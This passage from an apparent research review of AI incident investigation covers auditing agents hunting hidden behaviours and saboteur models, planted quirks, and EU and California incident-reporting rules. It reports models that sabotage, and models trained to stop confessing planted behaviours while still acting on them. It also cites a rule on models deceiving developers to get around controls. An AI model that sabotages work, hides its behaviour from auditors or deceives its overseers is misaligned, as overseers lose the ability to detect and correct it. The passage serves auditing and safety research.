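| The same objective | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| The same objective | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% of attempts |
| One of 14 hidden behaviours | AI agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| One of 14 hidden behaviours | The same agent with its best extra tool | 58.0% of runs |
| Hidden behaviours in the hardest group of models | The same agent, average over tools | 22.2% of runs |
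| Sabotage in three of five models | Human working with an agent | All five classified correctly |
| Sabotage in three of five models | Agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |

The agent working alone missed two saboteurs even though its transcripts contained clear evidence against both. All five models behaved oddly fairly often, so the averages and the overall report obscured the worst examples. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask for individual records as well as a summary. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the perfect score is weak evidence about models that have.

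Giving an auditing agent more tools does not always help. The most effective tool in AuditBench used a helper model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue. But steering the target towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the target then reported faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

Investigators may also credit a tool that inspects a model's internals for something they could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by known rules. Some models explained their true rule, some explained a false one, and some had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When models explained their rules truthfully, asking worked at least as well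 as any internal tool. For the other models, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Most of these exercises only require identifying a hidden behaviour, objective or rule, which is a smaller task than tracing a hazard to a cause in development. A correct answer can also be a guess. *DataTrace* (2026) addresses the problem of guessing in ordinary data systems. In its example, exchange rates with a shifted date make a company's reported daily revenue wrong by $3 million. An agent that blames the exchange rates earns full credit only if it inspected the evidence along the path from the rates to the revenue figure. Reviewers can hold a human team to the same standard by asking for evidence for every arrow in its graph.

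### Whether planted causes are too easy to find

A planted cause may leave traces that a natural one would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle succeeded 41.1% of the time on models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model.

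Quirks that the researchers blended into a model's normal training were also often among the hardest to find. They retrained only one quirk with three different orderings of the data, but the results barely changed, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between methods.

Planting can also distort results in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained the models on the same rules with a method that did less damage. In the models that regained the most general ability, the rules became easier to find with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal values into words. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a sound tool can look useless when the model is damaged.

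Current tools seem to help less with natural behaviours than with planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent a conversation and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words had all helped to find planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions here. They suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools revealed the cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. However, the two kinds of test also differ in their task, since one requires predicting the effect of an edit and the other requires naming a quirk.

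Planted causes are useful because nothing else supplies a known answer, and without one nobody can tell a correct investigation from a persuasive one. Zhong and colleagues add that a failure is informative even in an artificial setting, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. This holds as long as planting has not damaged the model. Success is harder to generalise from, and a reviewer should give it more weight if the method worked on causes planted in several ways.

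CHIVE offers a partial alternative because it measures the effects of real edits on natural behaviours, but it covers only causes that someone can change in the prompt. Testing a cause in the training data or architecture the same way would require retraining the model, which costs far more than the $1 to $2 of a typical CHIVE investigation.

### Repairs that remove only the symptom

A successful repair proves little about the cause of a hazard if the team trained the model on the test it had failed. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models, then trained the models not to confess to them. They collected prompts that had drawn out confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the admissions, and trained on the result. The models confessed far less often, even on new prompts, but still behaved as before. An investigator who tested the models only by asking about their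 behaviour would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

The same thing can happen with the braking system. Suppose engineers add the 500 frames from their failing night test to the training data, with correct labels. Misses on that test fall from 80% to 5%, but on newly filmed roads they fall only to 78%. The network has learned those 500 scenes but still handles other dark roads badly. Training Claude on imitations of its safety tests had a similar but milder result.

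The best protection is a second set of tests that the repair team never sees. Someone else should write them before the repair begins, and they should cover forms of the hazard that the original test did not.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition and the reporting deadlines. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes below.

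| Outcome | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines leave little time for retraining, so an early report can probably offer only a hypothesis about an upstream cause. The definition also focuses on losses, so a hazard that causes no harm does not count.

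Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The reporting duty in Article 73 is outside those sections, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

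Guidance has also been slow. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, and its Omnibus proposal two months later still listed the guidance as in preparation.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also have a code of practice. Its third draft called for an account of the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis". When Ezell and colleagues reviewed that draft in 2025, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. Without a standard of evidence, a provider could submit a plausible explanation that nobody had tested.

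Enforcement is nevertheless becoming more active. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious-incident reports. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act covered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones.

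California's SB 53 requires developers to report some events that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, a developer must report a frontier model that deceives the developer to get around its controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Sidhu and colleagues find that the largest gap is the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting. Aviation and other high-risk fields collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used equivalent. This makes traces harder to check, because near misses are a good source of failures that a team did not use to build its trace. Definitions of an incident also leave open whether the same fault in many copies of a model counts as one incident or many, so two investigators could report very different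 incident rates before and after the same repair.

Automatic monitoring is not enough by itself. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. Investigators also need organisational records, such as those showing who approved a design change.

### A checklist for the braking case

Suppose the carmaker's engineers claim that the detector misses cyclists at night because its training data contain too few of them. All the evidence below is invented.

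| Question | The team's evidence | Reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account predict new failures? | The team predicted that on another city's roads the detector would miss nearby cyclists at night but find distant ones by day. It missed 52 of 80 and 6 of 80. | Good |
| Does removing the cause remove the hazard, and does restoring it bring the hazard back? | Replacing 2,000 daytime images with night-time cyclists cut misses from 80% to 74%. Reversing the swap returned them to 80%. | A small effect, and nobody measured the car's distance from cyclists |
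| Does a comparable change leave the hazard in place? | Replacing the same daytime images with empty night roads gave 79%. | Good |
| Does the result hold across seeds? | Misses fell on four of five seeds. | Weak, with a 19% chance of luck |
| Did rival causes get the same effort? | The team spent 20 training runs on the data and none on downsampling or the loss function. | Fails |
| Did the team keep some tests away from the repair? | A separate group filmed and kept the test roads. | Good |

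The shortage of night images probably contributes to the misses, but the claim as written is too strong, because the detector still misses 74% of cyclists after the repair. Before the carmaker pays for more night filming, the reviewer should ask for ten more training runs with lighter downsampling, five on the original data and five with the added night images.
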